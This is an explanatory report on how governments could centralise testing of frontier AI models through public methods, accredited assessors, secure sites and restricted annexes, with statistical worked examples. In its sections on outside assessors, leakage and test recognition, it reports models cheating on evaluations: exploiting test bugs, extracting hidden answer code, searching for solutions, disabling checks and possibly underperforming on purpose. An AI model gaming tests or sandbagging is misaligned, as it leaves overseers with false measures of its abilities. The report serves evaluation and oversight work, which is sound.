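# Institutional structures for centralised testing of frontier AI models

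## What centralised testing of frontier AI means

Centralised testing of frontier AI means that one public authority sets the rules for testing the most capable AI models. The authority may run the tests itself or leave them to other bodies. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Laws often define frontier models by the computation used in training, for example more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines them by performance and includes every system no more than a year behind the best.

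An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The evaluations discussed here concern severe harms. Testers ask, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, or whether it could take over the research that produces its successors.

### One model, from developer to report

The American developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users on 1 September 2026. It tested the model first and described the results in its *System Card* (2026), a type of document that developers publish alongside new models. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It also rated the risk from automated AI research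 as low, because the model remained much less capable than the company's human researchers and engineers.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities, then examined the question of AI research. Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, along with answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member (METR, 2026). METR also had ten business days of access through an API, a connection for sending queries to a model that stays on the developer's computers. It used this access to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task that ends in a written report. These tests supplemented METR's main evidence, which was what Anthropic had told it and what it already knew about earlier models.

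METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card, where Anthropic cited the findings as consistent with its own view of the risk. METR did the work unpaid, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation takes no compensation for such assessments, though companies supply access and free use of their models. An outsider with no fee at stake therefore looked at the evidence, but the developer supplied most of it and influenced the summary's wording, and nobody else set the terms.

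### Testing a model and auditing a company

Testing a model is narrower than auditing its developer. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 later that September, it noted that the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own safety policies. An audit would check that. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They look at the whole company because a model can do harm without being released, through internal use or theft, and a biology test, for example, does not measure how well the company protects its servers.

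Auditors' confidence in their conclusions can also vary widely, and Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe it. At level 1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

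METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was close to an audit. METR studied how far AI was speeding up research across the company, with much more internal information than evaluators get for a single model. Anthropic then used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Outsiders therefore know METR's main conclusions, and know that they cannot check much of the evidence for them. As evaluators get deeper access, they will probably have to accept such limits on publication more often.

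### Who tests now

Developers run most of the tests on their own models. Governments come next, chiefly through two institutes.

The US testing body is CAISSI, a centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, which led to the centre's present name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and biological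 and chemical weapons.

The most important agreements date from 5 May 2026, when the centre signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This brought the number of developers to five, as the centre already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024. It had renegotiated those earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Under the terms described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, government evaluators may test models before public release, assess them again afterwards, and work in classified environments. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because when a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about whether it could have fulfilled it. Experts from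 other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By 5 May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

These agreements reversed the administration's earlier policy. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration had scrapped security reviews of AI as too burdensome, and changed course after Anthropic declared its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release because it was good at finding software vulnerabilities. It was still unclear which standards the centre would apply. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, urged the centre to publish what it tests for as well as whom it tests with.

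The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which also made an agreement with Microsoft in the same period. According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, the agreement covers research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. The two institutes have also done a joint evaluation, which NIST lists among its centre's recent work. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, argued that companies cannot do national security testing alone because government bodies have expertise that companies lack. This seems right for weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret, but it is less obvious for questions such as whether a model can automate AI research, which developers know most about.

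The rest are private bodies. Besides METR, they include Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, observed in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards made their results hard to compare. But demand is about to jump. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with a White House task force to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

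### What outside assessors are for

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of outside assessment: confirming, checking robustness, and supplementing.

An assessor who confirms a developer's own evaluation checks whether it holds up. The assessor may re-run the tests, examine whether they measure what they should, or trace the reasoning from the results to the claim that a model is safe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) took the third approach for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

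Checking robustness means testing the same safety claim by different methods that the assessor chooses, or attacking the safeguards as a criminal might. When METR (2026) ran its own software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and, in one task, extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The score depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts, which the final number alone would not have shown.

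Supplementing means lending the developer expertise or staff, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for a company's internal use. This can greatly improve the developer's work, but it gives the public no separate check on it. Centralised testing needs confirmation and robustness checks above all.

### The problem that the designs address

Self-testing is hard to trust even when the developer is honest, because the company running the test gains from a good result. Brundage and colleagues point to the poor record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries, and add that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding. Current law still leaves much of this work to developers. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public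 bodies can verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a first step and concludes that the state still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

Testing has itself caused harm. In summer 2026 it emerged that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations during testing. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, cites these incidents in arguing for consistent checks against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Taylor, who established the American testing centre, wants standardised tools that anyone can inspect.

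Publishing everything has two drawbacks, however. A detailed test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon also lists the steps at which an amateur gets stuck. Test questions published online also tend to end up in training data, so a later model may score well because it was trained on the answers. Testers therefore keep some tasks, called held-out items, secret. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that keeping them secret requires care, because a capable model may find answers that the testers believed they had hidden.

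Full secrecy fails in another way, by preventing outsiders from checking the tests. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, set up a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves no qualified outside party to catch errors. The public cannot see the unclassified side either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it.

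### The four parts

The designs covered here are meant to avoid this dilemma by giving each party only the information it needs. They combine a public method, accredited assessors, distributed secure testing and a restricted annex.

The public method is the published set of rules for designing, running, scoring and reporting an evaluation. It does not include the individual test items. The rules also cover how much elicitation assessors should attempt, which is the effort spent on tools, prompts and extra training to bring out a model's full ability. Everyone else can use the rules to judge whether the assessors followed them.

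Accreditation is the authority's formal recognition that an assessor is competent and independent enough for a stated kind of work. The authority lists the assessors that meet the method's general requirements, and can remove any that are careless. Developers may give access to those on the list. The restricted annex contains details left out of the method, such as threat details, held-out test items and the scores that should cause alarm. Only authorised people can see the annex, and accreditation helps determine who is authorised.

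Distributed secure testing brings these together at several protected sites, which might include a government laboratory, an assessor's own facility and the developer's premises. Suppose a developer has finished a model with strong hacking skills. An accredited assessor sends cleared staff to one of the sites, where they follow the public method to run tasks from the annex on a version of the model without safeguards. The authority receives the full results, and a shorter public report gives the conclusion and the assessor's level of access to the model. If the staff find that a task has leaked or become too easy, they report it, and the keepers of the annex replace it.

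Each part makes up for a weakness in the others. Without a common method, two assessors' results would not be comparable, and without accreditation, a developer could choose a lenient assessor. Without secure sites, every test of an unprotected model would be a chance to steal it. Without the annex, the authority would have to publish dangerous material or give up testing for it.

### What a state can centralise

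"Centralised" can refer to the rules, the approval of assessors, or the testing itself. A state can centralise any of these without the others, and different choices lead to three main arrangements.

In a state laboratory, public employees or a publicly funded centre run the tests, usually under rules the state has written. CAISI and the British institute are partial examples, because both depend on developers' cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a larger laboratory, a federally funded research centre under the Commerce Department.

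In a hub, a central authority sets the standards and approves the assessors, who do the testing. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. Liu proposes a similar structure for the classified benchmark, in which federally funded research centres would be the assessors and the agencies would keep the final decision.

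In a market of licensed verifiers, the government licenses private assessors, which compete for developers' business. Several American laws and bills call these assessors independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government sets the outcomes they must achieve and gives them more freedom to decide how. California has taken some early steps towards such a market with a framework that should make it easier for businesses to find third-party assessors, CIO Dive reported.

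The four-part design fits the hub most closely, because it centralises the rules and the approval of assessors but divides the testing among many parties. A state laboratory could adopt it by serving as one of the sites. The design could also work in a market, but only if competing verifiers accepted a common method, and freedom over methods is a large part of what the market's supporters want.

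## A public test method: what it contains and what it can leave out

Governments have started to write public methods for evaluating AI models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft of voluntary practices for choosing a test, running it and reporting the results, which the American testing centre opened for comment in January 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), builds on that draft. The network's members are the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and seven other countries.

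Both documents concern automated tests, in which software grades the answers. NAAIMES does not cover tests of AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own), attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human, or tests of how a model tends to behave. Testing for severe harms mostly requires these other methods, so a full method has to cover more than either document does.

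### From threat scenario to report

Suppose an authority wants to know whether a new model would let a criminal with little training break into a company's network. The method starts from a threat scenario, which sets out who would attack, what they would want and how the harm would come about. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year of testing, explains that evaluators need specific pathways to harm to translate a score into a risk. It adds that detailed work on those pathways often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. The authority can publish the kind of attacker, the kind of target and the rough scale of the harm, but it should hold back what it knows about particular groups and weak points in real networks.

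The public method next names the capability that would make the difference to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes "bottleneck" assessments, which test for a skill whose absence currently stops attackers. In a cyberattack, that skill might be moving from one compromised computer to the next until the attacker reaches valuable data. Publishing this does no harm, since any security textbook covers it. In biology, a precise list of the skills that novices lack would itself help them, so the public method might name only the general type of skill and leave the list to the restricted annex.

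Assessors then need tasks that stand in for real attacks, because letting a model attack a real company would be a crime. AISI often uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. The authority can publish the types of task, their number, their range of difficulty and how experts checked that they resemble real attacks. It withholds the tasks themselves and their solutions, but can release a few retired tasks as examples. *M-GATE* (2026), a harmless translation benchmark, likewise keeps its test set private and releases only examples that no longer count.

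The elicitation rules set how hard the assessor must try, including the computing budget and whether the developer must switch off the safeguards. NAAIMES warns against tuning prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score, which it ranks among the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for a first look, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. All of this can be public except specific tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, which criminals could also use.

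A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. AISI grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from under a year to more than ten years, and compares models in chemistry and biology with PhD-level experts. For the criminal in the example, it is probably better to compare two similar groups of novices, one using ordinary search engines and hacking tools and the other using the model as well. The authority can publish who took part, how long they had, what tools they used and how well they did. It should withhold the records of their attempts along with the tasks, because the records contain partial solutions.

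Scoring is simple when the model either finds the hidden text or does not. Open-ended answers need a rubric, which lists what a correct answer contains, and often another AI model to apply it. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators check such AI graders against human judgement on a representative sample. The authority can publish the general scoring rule, including what happens when a model cheats, but a rubric for a dangerous question is close to an answer key. The method for calculating uncertainty contains nothing sensitive, so the authority can publish all of it.

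AISI says it aims to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing the score. It is less clear whether the number should be published, because a developer that knows it is 20% could keep the score just below it by stopping elicitation early or training the model to fail. The authority can publish the capability it is worried about and record the number in the annex before testing begins. The public report should at least give the exact model version, the budget, the state of the safeguards and the score with its uncertainty. It should also be modest in its claims, since AISI thought in that first year that the science was too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe.

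### Why the rules and the tasks need different treatment

Readers of the method can judge whether the test makes sense without seeing the tasks. For example, they can object that the baseline group was too skilled or the budget too small. The risks of leaked answers and misuse come mainly from the tasks, so an authority can publish the method and withhold the tasks.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July, already works on this principle (NIST, 2026). It has a public plan, common metrics and data that participants never see. NIST runs the submitted models and publishes each score with a measure of its uncertainty. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a category for material that is sensitive but not secret. AITE began with three subjects (quantum dots, genomics and video events) and results from a single model,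 so it shows only that the arrangement can run on a small scale with harmless subjects.

Publishing the rules can, however, help a developer inflate its model's score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchleaking", where the test items themselves enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", where the developer trains on similar items instead or tunes the model to the answer format. Held-out items protect against benchleaking but only partly against benchmaxxing. *Gaperon* (2025) hints at how large the remaining effect could be. Its researchers deliberately trained a language model on the test items of many benchmarks, and scores also rose on some benchmarks they had left out, by up to 17 points on a set of healthcare questions. The score alone cannot show whether the gain reflects real knowledge or familiarity with the style of question.

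### How far public tests have leaked

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* has the most direct recent evidence. The researchers gave four public base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) a few solved examples and a new question, then let them keep writing after answering. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, its options or context, and the reference answer, none of which appeared in the input.

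Across 20 benchmarks, the models differed widely in how much of the test material they could reproduce. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. This correction is harsh because the model might have solved some leaked items anyway. However, the strict matching also misses items a model had seen but could not recite word for word.

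The same work found signs of leakage in finished models. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, produced text mentioning rules that existed only in a test's hidden grading code. Its predecessor did so on 1 of the 63. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task on harmonising a melody, its answer included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden grader checked, though nobody had supplied them. On 89 coding tasks that other researchers had slightly modified, its success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

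Answers can also leak while a test is running. NIST reports that the American centre checked its own logs and found models searching the internet for solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. At least 0.3% of the logs contained a success that came from cheating. On a software benchmark, some models disabled the checks that would have failed them. These rates are low but are lower bounds, and GPT-5.6 Sol's record suggests that newer models can cheat much more often. A method therefore needs rules for cutting off internet access where a task does not require it, and for searching the logs for cheating afterwards.

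*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) discusses keeping data private with a trusted third party, and argues for another remedy, which is to release test items in a form that people can use for evaluation but models cannot learn from. This would be attractive for ordinary benchmarks because anyone could rerun the test. It would not help with dangerous items, which the authority must also keep away from people.

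### What a score of 24% can establish

If the model solves 12 of 50 held-out tasks in the network test, it scores 24% and appears to have crossed the 20% threshold.

The authority wants to know what share of all tasks of this kind the model would solve, but the 50 tasks are only a sample. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. For an observed share s on n tasks, it contains every true share p that differs from s by at most 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). The factor 1.96 gives 95% confidence, meaning that over many such tests, roughly 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. With 12 of 50 tasks solved, the interval runs from about 14% to 37%. The threshold lies well inside this range, so the test cannot show whether the true share is above or below it.

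A 50-task test can establish little. The model would have to solve at least 16 tasks for the whole interval to lie above 20%, and at most 4 for it to lie below. Any result from 5 to 15 is inconclusive because the interval includes 20%.

With 96 of 400 tasks, the share is again 24%, but the interval is now about 20.1% to 28.4%, entirely above the 20% threshold. With 95 of 400, the lower end would fall below 20%, so the assessor's grading of one disputed task could change the verdict.

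Disputes over grading can change a result by far more than that. METR measures a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts as failures, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. An authority whose test method left the treatment of cheating open could choose whichever treatment supported the conclusion it wanted.

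The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent and representative. If 40 of the 400 tasks are variations on the same trick, the test provides less information than 400 independent tasks would, and the simple interval is too narrow. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its "generalized accuracy", which is its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. In tests of 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks, NIST found that a statistical model could often give more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques.

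Large sets of good tasks are scarce. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the final set should be 20–30% of the stock. A final set of 400 tasks would then need a stock of roughly 1,300 to 2,000, though an assessor might manage with fewer. Even so, the British institute's suite of short hacking challenges had 71 tasks when *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used it. Running each task several times gives a better idea of how reliably the model solves it, but does not increase the number of different tasks.

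### How weak elicitation misleads a large test

Adding tasks reduces only the error that comes from chance. Suppose the assessor had given the model a much smaller computing budget and it had solved 60 of the 400 tasks. That is 15%, with an interval from about 12% to 19%, all of it below the threshold. The assessor would appear to have strong grounds for clearing the model, even though it solves 24% of the tasks on a larger budget.

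Gaps of that size do occur. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the British institute, tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks and varied how many tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, each model could use. Models could keep submitting answers and were sometimes told whether an answer was correct. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million also added about 12 points. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on 12 problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, a far higher limit added almost nothing.

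Hacking is among the subjects where the token budget matters most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports time horizons for its cyber tasks, defined as the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For frontier models, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. No model completed the institute's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. The institute suggests that larger budgets help most where a model can check its own work, and a hacker can usually tell quickly whether an attack has worked.

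A small budget also biases results downwards, because it cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are usually the most worrying. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did, so a fixed limit will understate progress. AISI now runs its tests at several budgets and reports the full curve of score against budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a lower bound. A public method could require this kind of reporting, and could forbid any claim that a model is below a threshold while its score is still rising towards it.

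### When a model recognises the test

A secret test can still look like a test to a model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two kinds apart. They scored the models by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each family of closed models did best.

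A model that can recognise a test need not act on that ability. The danger is that it behaves well because it suspects a test, or deliberately underperforms on a dangerous task. Evidence on whether such suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which models that mentioned being tested tended to behave more safely, and one in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers.

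*SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, illustrates the difficulty. In hazardous tasks where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it showed suspicion of a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes where the model kept acting and receiving feedback. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it was suspicious and 39% of those where it was not. This is only a correlation, and suspicion may be more common in scenarios that are easier to handle safely. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a simulated test but then carried out the risky instruction.

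A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of records from one evaluation, but the true rate of recognition could be higher. The paper proposes narrowing the safety claim wherever behaviour under test is known to differ from behaviour in use. In the network example, evaluators would then report that the model solved 24% of the tasks under test conditions, without presenting that figure as its limit in a criminal's hands. For now, a method can require little more than this and NAAIMES's rule that evaluators report any signs of recognition they see.

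### One common method or several

If every assessor must follow the same method, an authority can compare models across years and companies. It can also check the assessors, for instance by giving several of them the same model and comparing their results. Supporters of a market of licensed verifiers would rather fix only the required outcome (for example, that a model must not enable a novice to break into a network) and let assessors compete over how to show that a model meets it. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum took a similar view of developers' own assessments, holding that any method that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid.

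Their best argument is that common methods go out of date. By May 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tasks, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Because the suite had no tasks that would take a person more than 12 hours, it could no longer measure the limits of the models' abilities. An authority that had written this suite into a regulation would have needed a new rule to replace it, while a competing assessor could have built harder tasks without one.

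Giving every model identical prompts can also treat models unequally, because the prompts may bring out the full ability of one and half the ability of another. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to bring out one model's ability to recognise tests could perform near chance on another. And if all assessors use the same method, they will all miss the problems it fails to detect.

If assessors use competing methods, someone must decide whether those methods meet the same standard. A developer choosing between an assessor who uses 50 million tokens and one who uses 2.5 million has an obvious reason to prefer the second, and both assessors could truthfully report that the model scored below 20%. To distinguish between the two results, the authority would need to compare the assessors' methods on common tasks, which would partly restore a common method.

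NAAIMES argues that scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders, but that prompts and settings may need to vary when the goal is to find out what a model can do. A public method could therefore fix the scoring rule, the treatment of cheating, the minimum budget and the form of the report. Assessors would run a common core of tasks under identical conditions, then try to get a higher score by any means they chose. The higher valid score would be compared with the threshold. The British institute's early plan for tiers of testing was similar, with quick automated tests for every model and weeks of tailored work by experts where those tests raised concern. This approach would keep most of the comparability, and competition would reward assessors for finding more capability, provided the developer did not choose between them.

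### Reproducible claims and hazardous evidence

In most sciences, other researchers can repeat an important experiment. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that in frontier AI, the more important claims are harder to check. A researcher who reports a score on an ordinary benchmark usually releases enough for others to check it, while a company that declares its model below a danger threshold often releases only a summary. The paper's example is Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims about it, even though a public technical report and independent evaluations existed.

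Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some evidence, such as a complete record of a biological weapons test, is too hazardous to release, and they propose three levels of disclosure. When release is harmless, researchers publish everything needed to rerun the test. When it is risky, they show the material in confidence to approved reviewers and publish a summary, which can still support a strong but qualified claim. When even confidential review is impossible, they may mention the result as context but may not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

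Their proposal is for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and does not extend to governments. An official who must decide about a release next week may reasonably act on evidence that a scientific reviewer would reject. Still, the third level is a useful check on the network test. If only the team that ran the test may see the 400 tasks, nobody else can discover that 40 of them were variations on one trick, or that the budget was too small for the hardest tasks. If a second cleared team can rerun them on the same version of the model, the result falls under the second level, and the tasks can stay secret. The authority would have to arrange this before the test by requiring the assessor to keep full logs and the developer to keep that version available.

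## Accrediting and licensing outside assessors

A second team can catch the first team's mistakes only if it is competent and has no reason to overlook them. An authority cannot watch every test, so it has to decide in advance which teams to trust. Laboratories that test drinking water or car parts already work under a system for deciding this, and in 2026 American legislators began to build parts of a similar system for AI.

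### From the authority to the person who signs

Laboratory testing usually involves four parties. A public authority decides which tests it needs and whose results it will accept. An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory can do those tests competently. The laboratory runs them, and named members of its staff take responsibility for particular tasks and approve the reports.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories, requires them to work impartially, show that their methods are valid, estimate the uncertainty of their results, and keep records that would let someone else repeat the work. They must also authorise individual staff for particular tasks. Accreditation covers only a stated scope, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water cannot claim accreditation for a pesticide test. An AI assessor could similarly be accredited for automated hacking tests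 but not for biology studies with human volunteers.

ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, bars them from offering the kind of testing they accredit or coaching laboratories on how to pass. They must reassess each laboratory at least every two years and make a new accreditation decision at least every five. Accreditation bodies in different countries inspect one another, which helps test reports from one country gain acceptance in another.

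ISO/IEC 17011 bars accreditation bodies from doing the work they accredit others to do. This matters for AI because governments may be tempted to give both jobs to their testing institutes. The American testing centre at NIST, for example, tests frontier models itself. It could not also accredit firms that do the same tests, because it would be deciding which rivals to admit. It could still write the public method and supply the materials for checking assessors, while another body decided which firms to accredit.

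### Common Criteria as a working model

The closest existing scheme is probably Common Criteria, under which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The criteria and the manual for applying them are public. Many types of product also have a public "protection profile", which lists the threats that such a product must resist and the security functions it needs.

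In the United States, a NIST programme accredits Common Criteria laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025. The National Information Assurance Partnership, which the National Security Agency runs, then approves them, reviews their evaluations and issues certificates. The company selling a product chooses an approved laboratory and pays it. About thirty countries recognise the certificates, within limits.

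The scheme shows that private laboratories can do sensitive security work under public rules, with one government body checking their competence and another checking their results. It also has two problems that would be worse for AI.

Certifying a product can take longer than a frontier model stays current. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000 and received its Common Criteria certificate in October 2002, whereas frontier developers now replace their models within months. A certificate also applies only to the version and configuration that the laboratory examined, but developers often change a model's tools and safeguards after release. Accrediting assessors avoids some of the delay because an approved assessor can start on a new model at once. Requiring a government certificate for every model would bring the delay back.

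It can also be hard to compare results from different laboratories. Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, not how secure the product is. Since 2014, countries have generally recognised one another's certificates only up to the second level, or for products evaluated against a jointly written profile. Deeper evaluations, like much of frontier AI testing, depend more on the evaluator's judgement, so it is harder to know whether two laboratories would reach the same conclusion.

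### Checking assessors with a reference model

An accreditation body can learn something about an assessor from its records and its staff's qualifications, but a more direct check is to have the assessor measure something the body has already measured. In proficiency testing, several laboratories receive the same sample, and the organiser compares each result with a reference value. For AI, the sample would be a reference model, a fixed version that the authority has already tested very carefully with a large computing budget.

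A standard way to score the comparison is

E = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

where x_lab is the assessor's result, x_ref is the reference value, and each U is the 95% uncertainty of that result, the number after the "±". The top of the fraction is the difference between the two results. The bottom is the largest difference that chance would normally produce. If the absolute value of E is above 1, the assessor fails.

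Suppose the reference model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, with an uncertainty of 5 percentage points, and the assessor finds 28%, with an uncertainty of 6. Dividing the difference of −12 points by the square root of 6² + 5², which is about 7.8, gives an E of about −1.5, so the assessor fails. If both results were free of systematic error, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in 300 attempts.

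The negative sign means that the assessor found too little ability, probably because it under-elicited the model. It may have used poor prompts, too few tokens or badly designed tools. The accreditation body should first rule out simpler explanations, such as a stricter grading rule or the wrong version of the model. The assessor found only 70% of the reference model's measured ability. If weak elicitation was the cause, and the assessor also found only 70% of the ability of a model that could solve 24% of the tasks in the network test, it would report about 17% and wrongly place that model below the 20% threshold.

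An assessor can pass this test by reporting a large uncertainty. If it reported 28% with an uncertainty of 12 points, E would be about −0.9, which is a pass. The accreditation body therefore has to limit how much uncertainty it will accept, and a low limit requires many tasks. Reducing the uncertainty to 6 points around a score of 28% takes roughly 215 independent tasks. With the 71 tasks in the British institute's suite of short hacking challenges, the uncertainty would be about 10 points, and the assessor in the example would only just fail.

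The formula also assumes that the errors in the two results are independent. If the authority and the assessor use the same tasks, their scores will rise or fall together when those tasks happen to be easy or hard, which makes the denominator too large and the test too lenient. Comparing the results task by task would detect smaller elicitation failures.

The hardest problem is setting the reference value. A chemist can prepare a water sample with a known amount of lead, but nobody knows the full ability of a frontier model. If an assessor scored 52% ± 6 on the reference model, E would be +1.5, formally a failure. The assessor might have counted the model's cheating as success, or found a better method than the authority's. To avoid penalising the most skilled assessors, a sensible scheme would investigate high scores separately and raise the reference value when they proved valid.

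A partial solution is to test assessors on a model with a deliberately hidden ability. Researchers have trained models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and an organiser using such a model knows what the assessor ought to find. Skill at uncovering an artificial restriction may not carry over to ordinary models, however. Assessors may also try harder when they know they are being tested, which is a reason to present some reference models as routine work.

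### The FRONTIER Act's licence

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would instead create a federal licence for independent verification organisations (IVOs). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and grant and revoke licences, acting as both authority and accreditation body.

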